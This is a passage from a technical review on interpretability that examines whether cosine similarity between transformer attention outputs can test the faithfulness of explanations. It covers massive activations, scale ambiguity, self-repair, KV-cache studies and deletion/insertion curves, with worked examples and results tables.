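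In longer texts, a few tokens can play the same role. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a handful of entries in models' internal vectors that were thousands of times larger than the median. In Llama2-7B, these occurred at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and their values hardly changed with the text. Setting four of them to zero cut average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%, but fixing them at their average values had almost no effect. Later layers attend heavily to these tokens. *Attention Sink in Transformers* describes the result as a sum of two parts:

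$$o = \sum_{j \in C} a_j v_j + \sum_{j \notin C} a_j v_j$$

where $C$ is the set of tokens with massive activations. The first part is nearly the same at every position and for every text, so it acts as a constant added to the attention output. When the model has an explicit constant of this kind to learn during training, the massive activations disappear.

Suppose two outputs share a constant part of length $b$, and each also has its own part of length $u$, with all three parts at right angles to each other. Their cosine is $b^2/(b^2+u^2)$. This is 0.8 if the constant part is twice as long as the individual parts and 0.9 if it is three times as long, even though the two inputs contribute nothing in common.

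Ordinary tokens can also produce a shared direction. Cunningham and Cirone found that their value vectors had an average cosine of about 0.2 with one another. If a head attends evenly to 100 tokens whose value vectors have equal lengths and pairwise cosines of exactly 0.2, deleting any 90 tokens leaves an output with a cosine of 0.86 to the original. The cosine stays high because averaging preserves the shared direction and cancels much of the rest. With value zeroing, the output also shrinks to 12% of its original length, which the cosine doesn't show. Any ten of these tokens would get the same retention score of 0.86, so the score would be no evidence that an explanation had found the right ones.

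In *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) estimated how much of a cosine comes from such background similarity. In nine models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they compared each head's output at a position with the value vector from that position. As a baseline, they used the value vector from a random earlier position in the same text. The baseline cosine was 48% to 63% of the original. In the largest model, the baseline was 0.198 and the original was 0.340, so the problem did not disappear with size.

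### Dominant dimensions and arbitrary scales

Sometimes the shared direction lies almost entirely in one or two entries of the vectors. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each entry added to the average cosine between random tokens in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. A single entry out of 768 supplied more than 99% of that average in one late layer of XLNet, and the largest entry supplied 76% in the last layer of GPT-2.

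A large but constant entry would raise every cosine without affecting which pairs were most similar. But in some late layers, the dominant entries also determined how the cosines differed between pairs. Removing one entry from XLNet's last layer left cosines that explained only 3% of the variation in the original ones. Timkey and van Schijndel then set each entry to zero in turn and measured the change in the models' predictions. The entries that dominated the cosine were generally not the ones that mattered most to the predictions.

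Attention outputs may have different dominant entries from vectors in the residual stream, but they also use relatively few directions. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that 39.1% of an attention output's dimensions are enough to recover over 99% of its effect on the model's loss, compared with 95.3% for the output of a feedforward network. A change in an unused direction lowers the cosine as much as an equally large change in a useful one.

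Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, found a related problem with using cosine similarity to judge whole layers. They compared the cosine between the vectors entering and leaving a layer with the accuracy lost when they removed that layer. The strength of the correlation was 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. They also proved that the layer that changes the vector's direction least can be essential, partly because other layers can make large changes in dimensions that don't affect the answer.

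A cosine can also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied recommender systems, which learn a vector for every user and every item and use dot products to predict which items a user will choose. Multiplying one entry of every user vector by 10 and dividing the same entry of every item vector by 10 leaves the dot products unchanged, but it changes the cosines between items. One common training objective does not favour any scale over another. In an extreme case, a valid choice of scale gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero.

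The cosines are unique under another objective, which penalises large user and item vectors separately, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether even these cosines are the best measure of similarity. Their proofs cover only linear models, though they expect similar or worse problems in deep networks.

An attention head's weights have a similar freedom. The head multiplies its inputs by a value matrix $W_V$ and later by an output matrix $W_O$. For any invertible matrix $D$, replacing these with $W_V D$ and $D^{-1}W_O$ gives the same final result, because $D$ and its inverse cancel, but it changes the vector between the two matrices and can change cosines computed from that vector. Basavaraj and Kumar computed their cosines from that intermediate vector. Attention-output similarity should use the vector after the output matrix, which does not depend on $D$.

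In *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) argues against Steck and colleagues that the fault lies in using a measure that doesn't match the training objective. If training forces every vector to have length one, as it does for some image and sentence encoders, the arbitrary scales disappear and the cosine is meaningful. Bouhsine accepts that deep networks trained without this constraint remain a problem, and that normalising their vectors after training doesn't help. Language models do not normally constrain attention outputs to length one, so this defence does not cover those outputs.

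An alternative measure would also need to suit its purpose. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) proposes one that reaches its maximum whenever the entries of two vectors rank in the same order, even if the vectors are not proportional. In 11 models, it predicted human judgements of sentence similarity better than the cosine did. But it could be worse at detecting the effect of a mask, because it treats more pairs of different vectors as perfectly similar.

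### When length can be ignored

Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the vectors it compares, which is sometimes useful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* uses it to compare the inputs that mattered for an answer with those that mattered for a written explanation of that answer. The total relevance in each case can depend on the attribution method or on details of the model's design. The thesis argues that ignoring this total is an advantage because only the distribution of relevance over the inputs is of interest. Ignoring the total also allows relevance scores to be added up over all the words of an explanation without favouring long explanations.

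This argument works when length reflects an arbitrary unit or a side effect of the calculation. Blocking a key in a single softmax head is one such case, because softmax's rescaling causes part of the change in length. The argument would also apply to a model that scaled every attention output to a fixed length before using it.

Cosine similarity ignores the length of the attention output, but most models add the output to the residual stream at its actual length, so a change in length can change the stream's direction. Suppose the vector already in the stream is (1, 0) and the attention output is (0, 1), giving a total of (1, 1). If a mask shrinks the attention output to (0, 0.1), its cosine with the original output is 1, but the new total is (1, 0.1), which has a cosine of only 0.77 with the old total.

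### Repairs and their limits

Subtracting the mean attention output $\mu$, computed at the same layer over many ordinary texts, can remove a direction that the outputs share. The similarity is then $\cos(o-\mu, o'-\mu)$. For example, (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.8, but subtracting a mean of (2, 0, 0) lowers it to 0.

The centred cosine depends on which texts are used to compute the mean $\mu$, and it becomes unstable when $o$ is close to $\mu$, because small differences between outputs then produce large angles. Blocking keys can also increase the weight on the tokens that supply the shared part, so that subtracting the original mean removes too little. The model may also depend on the shared part, since its performance collapses when massive activations are removed. A centred cosine should therefore accompany the ordinary one.

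Timkey and van Schijndel standardise each entry by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This stops a few entries from dominating the cosine, and it brought cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity. But it also magnifies entries that barely vary, whether or not the model uses them. They mention rank correlation as an alternative, which is less sensitive to extreme entries but discards the size of the differences between entries.

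Scoring heads separately can reveal changes that the whole-layer output hides, as in Busigin and Pinter's experiment. But it produces many scores, and choosing the best heads after seeing the results would make an explanation look better than it is. Weighting each head by its contribution to the layer's output would keep minor heads from counting as much as major ones, but some contributions are negative because heads can oppose one another. Separate scores also miss cases where changes in two heads cancel.

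The simplest way to restore information about length is to report the ratio $\|o'\|/\|o\|$ alongside the cosine. Another option is the relative error, $\|o-o'\|/\|o\|$, which equals $r$ when the mask zeroes a value. For the token that supplies 90% of the output, the length ratio is 0.1 and the relative error is 0.9, so either would reveal the change. The length ratio is the better companion to the cosine, because the two together always determine the relative error:

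$$\left(\frac{\|o-o'\|}{\|o\|}\right)^2 = 1 + \left(\frac{\|o'\|}{\|o\|}\right)^2 - 2\,\frac{\|o'\|}{\|o\|}\cos(o,o')$$

The cosine and the relative error do not always determine the length ratio. If the cosine is 1 and the relative error is 0.3, masking may have shrunk the output to 0.7 times its original length or lengthened it to 1.3 times.

Even when length is measured, the result depends on how the token is masked. Suppose a token in a single softmax head has an attention weight of 0.9 and a value vector equal to the output $o$. Blocking its key leaves $0.1o$, which the softmax rescales to exactly $o$. The cosine and the length ratio are then both 1, and the relative error is 0. Only zeroing the value would show how much the token had supplied. Measuring length also does not solve the problem of dominant entries, which Timkey and van Schijndel found distort Euclidean distance too.

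The dot product depends on the vectors' lengths as well as the angle between them. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (Halevi, Tzach and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare the outputs of BERT's heads at different tokens. In a deletion test, dividing $o \cdot o'$ by $\|o\|^2$ gives exactly $1-c$ when the mask zeroes values. This ratio measures how much of the output remains along its original direction but misses perpendicular changes, so it complements the cosine.

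Comparison with random masks of the same size can correct for a high background cosine. For the deletion form, one way to rescale the score is

$$\frac{1-\cos(o,o'_{\text{without }S})}{1-\overline{\cos}_{\text{random}}}$$

A value of 1 means masking the explanation's tokens lowers the cosine as much as an average random mask does, and a higher value favours the explanation. In the earlier example with tokens A, B and C, deleting the decisive token scores 1.6, which is easier to interpret than a margin of 0.0007. But if the random cosines are all very close to 1, the denominator is tiny and small errors can change the ratio greatly. Reporting the margin and the spread of the random scores alongside the ratio is safer.

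Basavaraj and Kumar's results suggest that correcting for the baseline helps only modestly. They removed the component of each head's output aligned with its own value vector, one head at a time, and measured the effect on the model's loss. The original cosine correlated with this effect at 0.46 in GPT-2, 0.15 in Pythia-160M and −0.03 in Pythia-410M. After they subtracted the baseline, the correlations were 0.28, 0.19 and 0.25. The correction made the results more consistent across models, but it weakened the correlation in GPT-2 and left all three low. Noisy measurements in the Pythia models may partly explain this.

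Rescaling also cannot recover information the cosine leaves out. If a token supplies 90% of the output and points in the same direction as the output, deleting it doesn't change that direction. Its deletion cosine is therefore 1, and its rescaled score is 0 whenever random masks change the output's direction at all.

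## Whether a similar attention output means a faithful explanation

Reporting length as well as angle would fully describe how a mask changes an attention output. But that output comes from one layer, while an explanation is about the model's answer. Using the measure to test faithfulness therefore requires an argument that connects the layer's output to the answer, and that argument is stronger for the retention form than for the deletion form.

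### The argument for the measure

An attention layer affects the rest of the model only through the vectors it adds to the residual stream. If a mask hides some tokens from one layer but leaves the layer's output exactly the same at every position, later layers receive the same input and compute the same answer. If the output changes, the layer must have been using the hidden tokens. On this argument, an explanation is faithful if its tokens are enough to reproduce the layer's output, or if the output changes when the mask hides them.

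Real masks nearly always change the output a little, so the argument also needs small changes in the output to have small effects on the answer. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightKV*, set out this step for a method that evicts less useful tokens from a model's cache. For a softmax head, let $\varepsilon$ be the discarded tokens' total attention weight and $C$ the greatest length of any value vector. They prove that

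$$\|o - o'\| \le 2C\varepsilon$$

The proof splits the original output into the discarded tokens' part, $h_E$, and the kept tokens' part, $h_K$. Softmax rescales the kept part, so

$$o - o' = h_E - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,h_K$$

The length of $h_E$ is at most $C\varepsilon$ and that of $h_K$ is at most $C(1-\varepsilon)$, so neither term on the right can be longer than $C\varepsilon$. Dong and colleagues assume that the later layers are locally Lipschitz, which means that the logits change by at most some constant $L$ times the change in the attention output. Under this assumption, discarding tokens that receive little attention can change the logits only slightly.

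The guarantee is weak when $L$ is large. If $L$ is 1,000 and the longest value vector has length 1, discarding 1% of the attention could still change the logits by as much as 20. The guarantee also depends on the distance between the two outputs, which can be large even when their cosine is 1.

The deletion form has a further limitation because it infers a changed answer from a changed attention output. The Lipschitz assumption only sets an upper limit on the effect of that change, and later layers may not respond to it at all. The retention form doesn't have this problem, since it infers a similar effect from a similar output, which the assumption supports.

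It can also be hard to predict from the size of a change how later layers will respond. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) examined how language models handle prompts with missing, replaced or misspelt words. The study moved the model's internal vector part or all of the way from its value on the clean prompt to its value on the corrupted one, and compared the resulting change in a logit with a straight-line forecast from the gradient. The forecast was close for a quarter of the distance. Over the full distance, its errors in the final layer were six to eight times larger for prompts the model got wrong than for prompts it got right. These vectors came from the residual stream, not attention outputs, but the result suggests that the Lipschitz step is least reliable for large changes, such as those that hiding most of a text would cause.

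### Objections to the measure

An explanation that includes every token gets a perfect retention score because the mask hides nothing. Subtracting the average score of random token sets of the same size removes this advantage. The only set as large as the full text is the full text itself, so the difference is 0. Without this subtraction, the cosine partly depends on how many tokens the explanation includes, so reports should give that count.

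If explanations must be short, one that correctly lists the words behind the answer could still score badly when the head spreads its attention widely. *Beyond Sparse Weights* (Yang and Li, 2026) shows that a head can have only a few large attention weights and still spread most of its attention over many small ones. If the attention scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, covering 90% of the attention in a long text takes about 61% of the tokens.

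Explanations that choose tokens by attention weight have some of the same circularity as those from Value Zeroing. For a given number of tokens, keeping those with the most attention minimizes $\varepsilon$, and therefore the limit on how far the output can move. This gives attention-based explanations an advantage in the retention form that is unrelated to the model's answer. Using this score to compare attention with gradients would bias the comparison towards attention.

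The circularity is only partial, because the value vectors matter too. Yang and Li show that

$$o' - o = \varepsilon\,(o' - \bar{v})$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the attention-weighted average of the hidden tokens' value vectors. The attention weights determine $\varepsilon$, but the difference in brackets also depends on the values. Tokens with half of a head's attention can be hidden without changing the output if their average equals that of the visible tokens.

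A more serious objection is that a single layer does not make the decision. Garg and Beck trained a ten-layer transformer with no feedforward networks to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. While testing how it coped with corrupted sequences, they switched off up to all eight heads in one layer. Accuracy, averaged over the choice of layer, stayed close to normal. Removing a typical layer's attention output therefore had little effect on accuracy, so an explanation that reproduced that output perfectly would reveal little about the answer.

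The position also matters. Garg and Beck replaced internal vectors in the corrupted run with those from the clean run, one position at a time. In the first layer, restoring a corrupted position affected the correct answer's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring uncorrupted positions had the larger effect, and in the late layers nearly all the effect was at the final position. A score computed only at the final position would therefore miss most of what an early layer contributes. Averaging the score over all layers does not solve this, because it weights them equally.

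The cosine also doesn't show whether a phrase supports or opposes the model's answer. Its formula doesn't include the answer, so the score would be the same whichever answer the explanation was about. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model classifies a restaurant review containing both "good service" and "horrible garbage" as negative. Masking either phrase can change the attention output, but only "horrible garbage" supports the classification.

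Liu and colleagues measured how often explanations get the direction of an effect wrong. They removed the token or image region with the largest weight and checked whether the model's confidence moved as the weight implied. Attention weights are never negative, so removing the most attended item should always lower confidence. Instead, confidence rose in 31% of Yelp reviews, 28% of news articles and 40% of questions about images. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient cut these error rates to 2%, 3% and 6%. Using only the gradient's sign gave 16%, 18% and 27%, so the gradient's size also helped.

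Common tests on the model's final output did not reliably detect these errors either. They gave similar scores to explanations with the right and wrong signs, probably because they average over large groups of tokens, where one misleading top-ranked token makes little difference. But unlike the cosine, these tests record whether confidence rises or falls, so examining individual tokens can recover the sign.

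One partial fix is to measure the change in the attention output along the direction that matters for the answer. Let $w$ be the vector whose dot product with the residual stream gives the answer's logit. The mask directly removes $(o - o') \cdot w$ from that logit. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call a component's direct contribution to a logit its direct effect. In the earlier example with tokens A, B and C, the classifier multiplies the second coordinate by 5, so $w$ is (0, 5). Deleting C lowers the logit by 3, and deleting A raises it by 2. The signs correctly show that C supported the classification and A weakened it, even though the two cosines were almost the same.

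The simple classifier has no later layers, so the direct effect of its attention output is the whole effect. In a transformer, the direct effect omits effects through later layers, and its calculation holds the final normalisation of the residual stream fixed. The direct effect is a useful addition to cosine similarity at late layers, but it is less useful at early layers, whose output acts mostly through the rest of the model.

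There is a good case for using cosine similarity to compare final embeddings when a model has no decision to explain. In an image encoder like those RELAX explains, the vector is the output, and there is no answer for a pixel to support or oppose. This case does not extend to an attention output inside the encoder, which still has to pass through later layers. Whether a pixel supports or opposes a result also matters again once someone uses the embedding for a task such as finding similar scans, because the pixel can then move a particular scan up or down the results.

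### From a similar output to similar behaviour

How much these objections matter depends on how often similar attention outputs lead to the same behaviour. The closest evidence comes from work on corrupted prompts and on more efficient ways to compute attention. The studies don't evaluate explanations, and they differ in which internal quantities they compare.

Garg and Beck's results on number-sequence models give the measure some support. They took the cosine between the internal vectors for the clean and corrupted sequences at the final position, and used it to predict whether the model would still give the right answer. The AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher cosine than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.80 to 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a useless predictor. They kept the amount of corruption the same within each comparison, so the cosine's predictive power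 did not merely reflect how many numbers had changed.

This result concerns small models, a simple task and the whole residual stream. In five pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, a linear classifier trained on the full internal vector captured information about success that the cosine did not. The classifier predicted failures with an average AUC of 0.78 using only the corrupted prompt's vector after the first block, without the clean prompt.

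Bai, Dong and colleagues (*IndexCache*, 2026) tested attention-output cosine more directly. They worked with a 30-billion-parameter model in which a small network at each layer, the indexer, selects 2,048 tokens for that layer to attend to. To save computation, they wanted some layers to reuse an earlier layer's selection. For each pair of layers, they computed the cosine between the later layer's attention output with its own selection and with the earlier layer's selection. They then found the arrangement with the highest total cosine.

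This calculation resembles the retention form, but it uses the earlier layer's selection instead of an explanation. The table shows the results when half of the layers kept their indexers. MRCR, GraphWalks and RULER test how well a model uses long texts.

| How the layers were chosen | MRCR | GraphWalks | RULER | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers keep their indexers | 24.5 | 49.6 | 87.9 | 54.0 |
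| Evenly spaced | 22.0 | 46.6 | 83.6 | 50.7 |
| Highest attention-output cosine | 22.9 | 43.5 | 82.9 | 49.8 |
| Lowest prediction error | 24.7 | 49.5 | 87.8 | 54.0 |

Choosing layers by cosine similarity did no better than spacing them evenly. A better arrangement did exist, because choosing layers by the whole model's prediction error on sample texts recovered the original performance. Bai and colleagues suggest that a token selection reused from an earlier layer can omit a few tokens whose importance appears only in later layers.

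The way the cosine was used may explain part of the failure. Adding up the cosines treats all layers as equally important, and measuring each pair separately misses interactions between changes in several layers. The result is still strong evidence against using the average attention-output cosine over layers to measure the effect on the model.

*ForesightKV* reports more mixed results. Dong and colleagues compared their method for discarding tokens with three existing methods, H2O, SnapKV and R-KV. The table shows the results when each method kept about 2,000 tokens. The third column gives the model's loss, or prediction error, on existing texts, relative to its loss with the full cache. GPQA contains science questions and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

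| Method | Attention-output cosine | Relative loss | GPQA score | LiveCodeBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForesightKV | 0.989 | not reported | 51.3 | 61.1 |
| H2O | 0.985 | 1.09 | 29.7 | 42.5 |
| SnapKV | 0.982 | 1.13 | 34.8 | 48.1 |
| R-KV | 0.978 | 1.16 | 40.0 | 52.0 |

ForesightKV had the highest cosine and the best scores, which Dong and colleagues present as support for their method. But among the other three methods, those with a higher cosine had lower scores on both tests. The cosine did rank these three correctly by loss. With about 1,000 tokens, it also ranked them correctly on GPQA, but not on LiveCodeBench.

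One possible reason for the difference is that loss on an existing text averages over all its words, while a test answer can depend on just a few words. Dong and colleagues found that discarding tokens increased loss the most, in relative terms, on words the model had originally predicted with confidence. The worst errors often involved numbers and symbols. In one example, the model's prediction for the product 8 × 9 × 5 × 7 changed from 2520 to 8520. An error like this can make a solution wrong while barely changing the average cosine.

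Cosine similarity ignores length, but this cannot explain every mismatch, because mismatches also occur with squared error, which accounts for length. *Counterexamples to Local Reconstruction Gain as a Proxy for Final Fidelity* (Hoshi, Miyashita and Deguchi, 2026) studies models that compute exact attention over only 84 tokens of a 65,536-token prompt, plus the text they have already generated. Some methods add an estimate of what the remaining tokens would have contributed. The paper tests whether an estimate that brings one layer's attention output closer to that of full attention also brings the model's predictions closer to those of the full model.

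Hoshi and colleagues tested 36 combinations of model, estimation method, layer and task. The estimate clearly improved the layer's output in 26 of them, but in five of those 26 it also made the predictions worse. Two of the five remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and Hoshi and colleagues measured these two in more detail. In the first, the estimate typically reduced the layer's squared error by 38% but increased the difference between the model's predictions and the full model's by 4.6%. In the second, these figures were 10% and 0.9%. Both results recurred on new prompts, although in the first case the improvement in the layer's output on those prompts depended on how the errors were averaged.

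Replacing the estimate with full attention in the same layer brought the predictions closer to the full model's, by 4.7% and 3.1%. Restoring the layer's output exactly therefore helped, although restoring it approximately had done harm. This is consistent with the argument for the measure, which is sound if the output stays the same but doubtful if the output is only similar.

Such reversals were uncommon, and the local error was still useful for finding faults. In a separate experiment, Hoshi and colleagues switched off the estimates in layers where the estimates had increased the local error. This brought the predictions closer to the full model's in 11 of 12 comparisons. However, a good local score did not guarantee better predictions. Compared with using no estimates at all, the repaired versions were better in three cases, worse in five and not clearly different in four.

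*Close Enough is Nowhere Near* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026) reports a far larger failure, but for cached keys and values rather than attention outputs. The paper tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about short passages. With its own cache of the full passage, the model answered 66.5% of the questions correctly. With the answer masked out of the passage, it scored 18% by inferring the answer from the rest. Adding random noise to the cache of the masked passage reduced this to 12% at a cosine of 0.999 and 0.5% at a cosine of 0.995. A genuine cache, computed by the same model from the unmasked passage, had a slightly lower cosine of 0.9949 but scored 44.5%.

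The gap between 44.5% and 0.5% exaggerates the problem, because the genuine cache contained the answer and the noisy one did not. Comparing 0.5% with 18% is fairer, since neither cache contained the answer, and it still shows that noise at a cosine of 0.995 left the model unable to use the passage.

In another test, Deng and colleagues altered the cache of only the first of the model's 28 layers. Random noise cut the score from 66.5% to 3%. Replacing each key with the most similar one from other passages gave a score of 69.5%, even though the average cosine between the old and new keys was 0.82 in both cases.

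They attribute these failures to softmax, which makes keys compete for attention, so a small change in the keys can direct most of the attention to the wrong tokens. If they are right, the attention output should often reveal the problem, because it is computed after the softmax. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence against attention-output similarity, but they are a good reason to doubt that a cosine of 0.995 between two internal vectors means they will have similar effects on the model.

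*CacheBridge* (Qu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. It converts one model's cache so that a larger model can use it instead of processing the text again. An earlier method fits the converted keys and values to those the larger model would have computed. CacheBridge further adjusts the values so that the resulting attention outputs match the larger model's. The table compares the two methods on QuALITY, a set of questions about long documents, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a short passage. Scores are percentages of the larger model's normal score.

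| Models | QuALITY: change in cosine | QuALITY: change in score | HellaSwag: change in cosine | HellaSwag: change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14B to 32B | +0.102 | +13.6 | −0.110 | +5.3 |
| Qwen3, 8B to 14B | +0.195 | +52.8 | −0.051 | +25.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | +0.075 | +18.8 | −0.018 | 0 |
| Ministral 3, 3B to 14B | +0.190 | +53.7 | +0.237 | +26.4 |
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | +0.330 | +71.4 | +0.499 | +44.5 |

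On QuALITY, the attention-output cosine and the score both rose for all five pairs, and larger increases in one generally went with larger increases in the other. The accuracy of the converted values predicted the score less well, because it fell for three of the pairs. Qu and colleagues reasonably conclude that comparing attention outputs reveals something that comparing keys and values misses.

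On HellaSwag, the cosine fell for three pairs, but the score rose for two of them and stayed the same for the third, so these results do not support the same conclusion. The accuracy of the converted values rose and fell for the same pairs as the cosine, so neither predicted the score better. QuALITY was also a favourable test, because Qu and colleagues had used documents from it to adjust the values. CacheBridge differs from the earlier method in other ways, so the higher scores may not all come from better attention outputs.

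A score can rise while the cosine falls because the original attention output is not always the best one for the task. Yang and Li analyse a head with one informative token among many irrelevant ones. Keeping only the most attended tokens removes much of the noise and can give a better result than full attention when the task is to find that token, but full attention is better when the task is to combine information from the whole text. In the worked example, keeping only token C likewise gave a more confident answer despite a lower cosine.

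### When later layers compensate

In most of these failures, a small change in an internal vector had a large effect on the model's behaviour. A component's output can also change a great deal with little effect on behaviour, because later layers compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that removing one attention layer from a language model made another layer compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might have taught it to cope with missing parts.

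Rushing and Nanda found the same behaviour, which they call self-repair, when they replaced the output of a single attention head with its output on unrelated text. They measured it on ordinary text in several families of models. If later components did not respond, the correct word's logit would change by exactly the change in the head's direct effect. They define self-repair as the difference between the two:

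$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3.

Some of this comes from normalisation, without any adjustment by later heads or neurons. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the divisor falls to $S'$ and everything that remains grows. For a head in the last layer whose output goes straight to the logits,

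$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the correct word's logit is 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51, or −0.31. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair overall.

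Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that partly erase what earlier components have written. If a head's output is missing, these neurons have less to erase, so the final result changes less than expected. Different neurons do this on different prompts. The amount of self-repair also varies greatly from word to word, and it is sometimes so large that removing a helpful head improves the prediction.

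These experiments replaced or removed whole heads and layers. Blocking a token in only one layer also changes that layer's output, and the later, unmasked layers could compensate in the same way. A deletion test would then give a low cosine even though the model's answer stayed the same.

Masking a token can change the attention output enough to give a low cosine, yet leave the final answer the same because later layers compensate. The low cosine is then misleading if the explanation is meant to show that the answer would have been different without the token. But if it is meant to show that the model used the token in its original computation, the low cosine may be right, and a test on the final answer would wrongly reject the explanation. This is an advantage of measuring at the attention output, before later layers can compensate.

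The cosine alone cannot distinguish this case from one in which the mask changed something the model never used, but the direct effect can help. If deleting a token removes a large direct contribution to the answer's logit and the logit hardly changes, later components have probably compensated. If the direct contribution is close to zero, the change may have been irrelevant, or it may have mattered only through later layers. Self-repair varies too much from word to word for a single example to show which case applies.

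### A stable attention map that explains only some decisions

A model can also have a consistent attention pattern that its decisions do not depend on. Won (2026), in *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, studied a detector of two kinds of fake speech, replayed recordings of a real voice and synthetic speech. The detector uses six groups of acoustic measurements, such as irregularities in the voice, to attend over thirteen layers of a large speech model. The resulting 78 attention weights appear to show which layers the detector relies on.

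The map was stable when Won recalculated it 200 times from random resamples of the recordings. The rank correlation between the resulting maps averaged 0.99, and the largest weight was in the same place every time.

Won then removed each of the thirteen layers from the attention calculation in turn and measured the increase in the detector's error rate. For replayed recordings, removing layers with more attention generally raised the error rate more, with a correlation of 0.62 (p = 0.03). For synthetic speech, the correlation was −0.28 (p = 0.35), which gives no evidence that the map was faithful.

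A second experiment suggests why. The detector bases its decision on both the attention output and a plain average of the thirteen layers, which bypasses attention. Setting the attention output to zero raised the error rate on replayed recordings from 2.00% to 2.76%, but lowered it on synthetic speech from 2.19% to 1.52%. An explanation that reproduced the attention output with a cosine of 1 would therefore still not identify what made the detector's decisions accurate.

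The study covers one detector from a single training run, and thirteen layers is a small sample for estimating a correlation. Won also ranked layers of a speech model rather than words, and tested attention weights rather than cosines between outputs. But the second experiment is easy to repeat for attention-output similarity by replacing the chosen layer's whole attention output with zeros or with its average over many texts and checking whether the answer changes. If it does not, the layer may be irrelevant to the answer or later layers may have compensated. In either case, a high cosine at that layer is not evidence that the explanation accounts for the answer.

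## Deletion and insertion curves and other tests on the model's output

Most published faithfulness tests measure the model's final output instead of one layer's attention output. They hide tokens or pixels according to an explanation, run the whole model again and record the probability of the original prediction. Distribution shift affects these tests too, but their results include the effects of all the later layers.

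### Drawing the curves

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed deletion and insertion curves for image classifiers because they wanted a test of heat maps that depended only on the classifier. Researchers had often judged a heat map by whether it covered the object in the picture. But a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road under it, and a map that correctly highlighted the road would then score worse.

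The procedure is the same for text. Rank the tokens from most to least important, and record the probability $p_0$ that the model gives its predicted class on the full input. Remove the highest-ranked tokens, run the model again and record $p_1$. Continue until no tokens are left. The deletion curve plots these probabilities against the share of tokens removed. With $K$ equal steps, the area under it is

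$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}$$

If the ranking is right, the probability falls early on the deletion curve and the area under the curve is small. The insertion curve starts from an empty input and adds the highest-ranked tokens first, so a good ranking gives a large area.

In the earlier example with tokens A, B and C, the classifier's attention output is undefined when no tokens are present. Setting it to the zero vector gives a logit of −1.5 and a probability of 0.18.

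| Ranking | Probability as tokens are removed | Deletion area | Probability as tokens are added | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | 0.82, 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.18, 1.00, 0.97, 0.82 | 0.82 |
| A, B, C | 0.82, 0.97, 1.00, 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18, 0.18, 0.18, 0.82 | 0.29 |

The ranking that starts with C, the decisive token, does much better on both curves. The retention form of the cosine had ranked C last.

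The two areas swap places between the rows, and this is no accident. Adding tokens from the top of a ranking produces the same partial inputs as removing them from the bottom. If both curves use the same kind of mask, the insertion area of a ranking therefore equals the deletion area of the reversed ranking. (A and B are interchangeable here, so reversing C, A, B amounts to A, B, C.)

Petsiuk and colleagues used different masks for the two curves. For insertion, they started from a heavily blurred copy of the image instead of a plain canvas, because a classifier can mistake an oval patch on a plain canvas for a balloon. This raised the insertion scores of every explanation method they tested. For deletion, they replaced pixels with a constant value instead of blurring them, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

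*RISE* also introduces an explanation method of the same name, which hides random parts of an image and averages the masks, weighting each by the probability the model gives the class under that mask. The deletion and insertion curves measure the same probability under masking, so RISE's scores on them are partly circular, as are Value Zeroing's scores on the cosine. RELAX has the same form as RISE but uses a cosine in place of the probability.

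### Words that depend on each other

Removing tokens cumulatively partly solves occlusion's problem with redundant evidence. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", the probability falls once both are gone. How much this helps depends on which curve the evaluator draws.

Suppose a text has ten tokens, two of which matter. In one model, either of these tokens is enough to keep the probability at 0.9, and it falls to 0.1 only when both are removed. Another model needs both tokens, so removing either one lowers the probability to 0.1. The table compares a ranking that puts the two tokens at the top with one that puts the first at the top and the second at the bottom.

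| Model and curve | Both words at the top | One at the top, one at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough, deletion area | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Either word is enough, insertion area | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Both words needed, deletion area | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Both words needed, insertion area | 0.78 | 0.14 |

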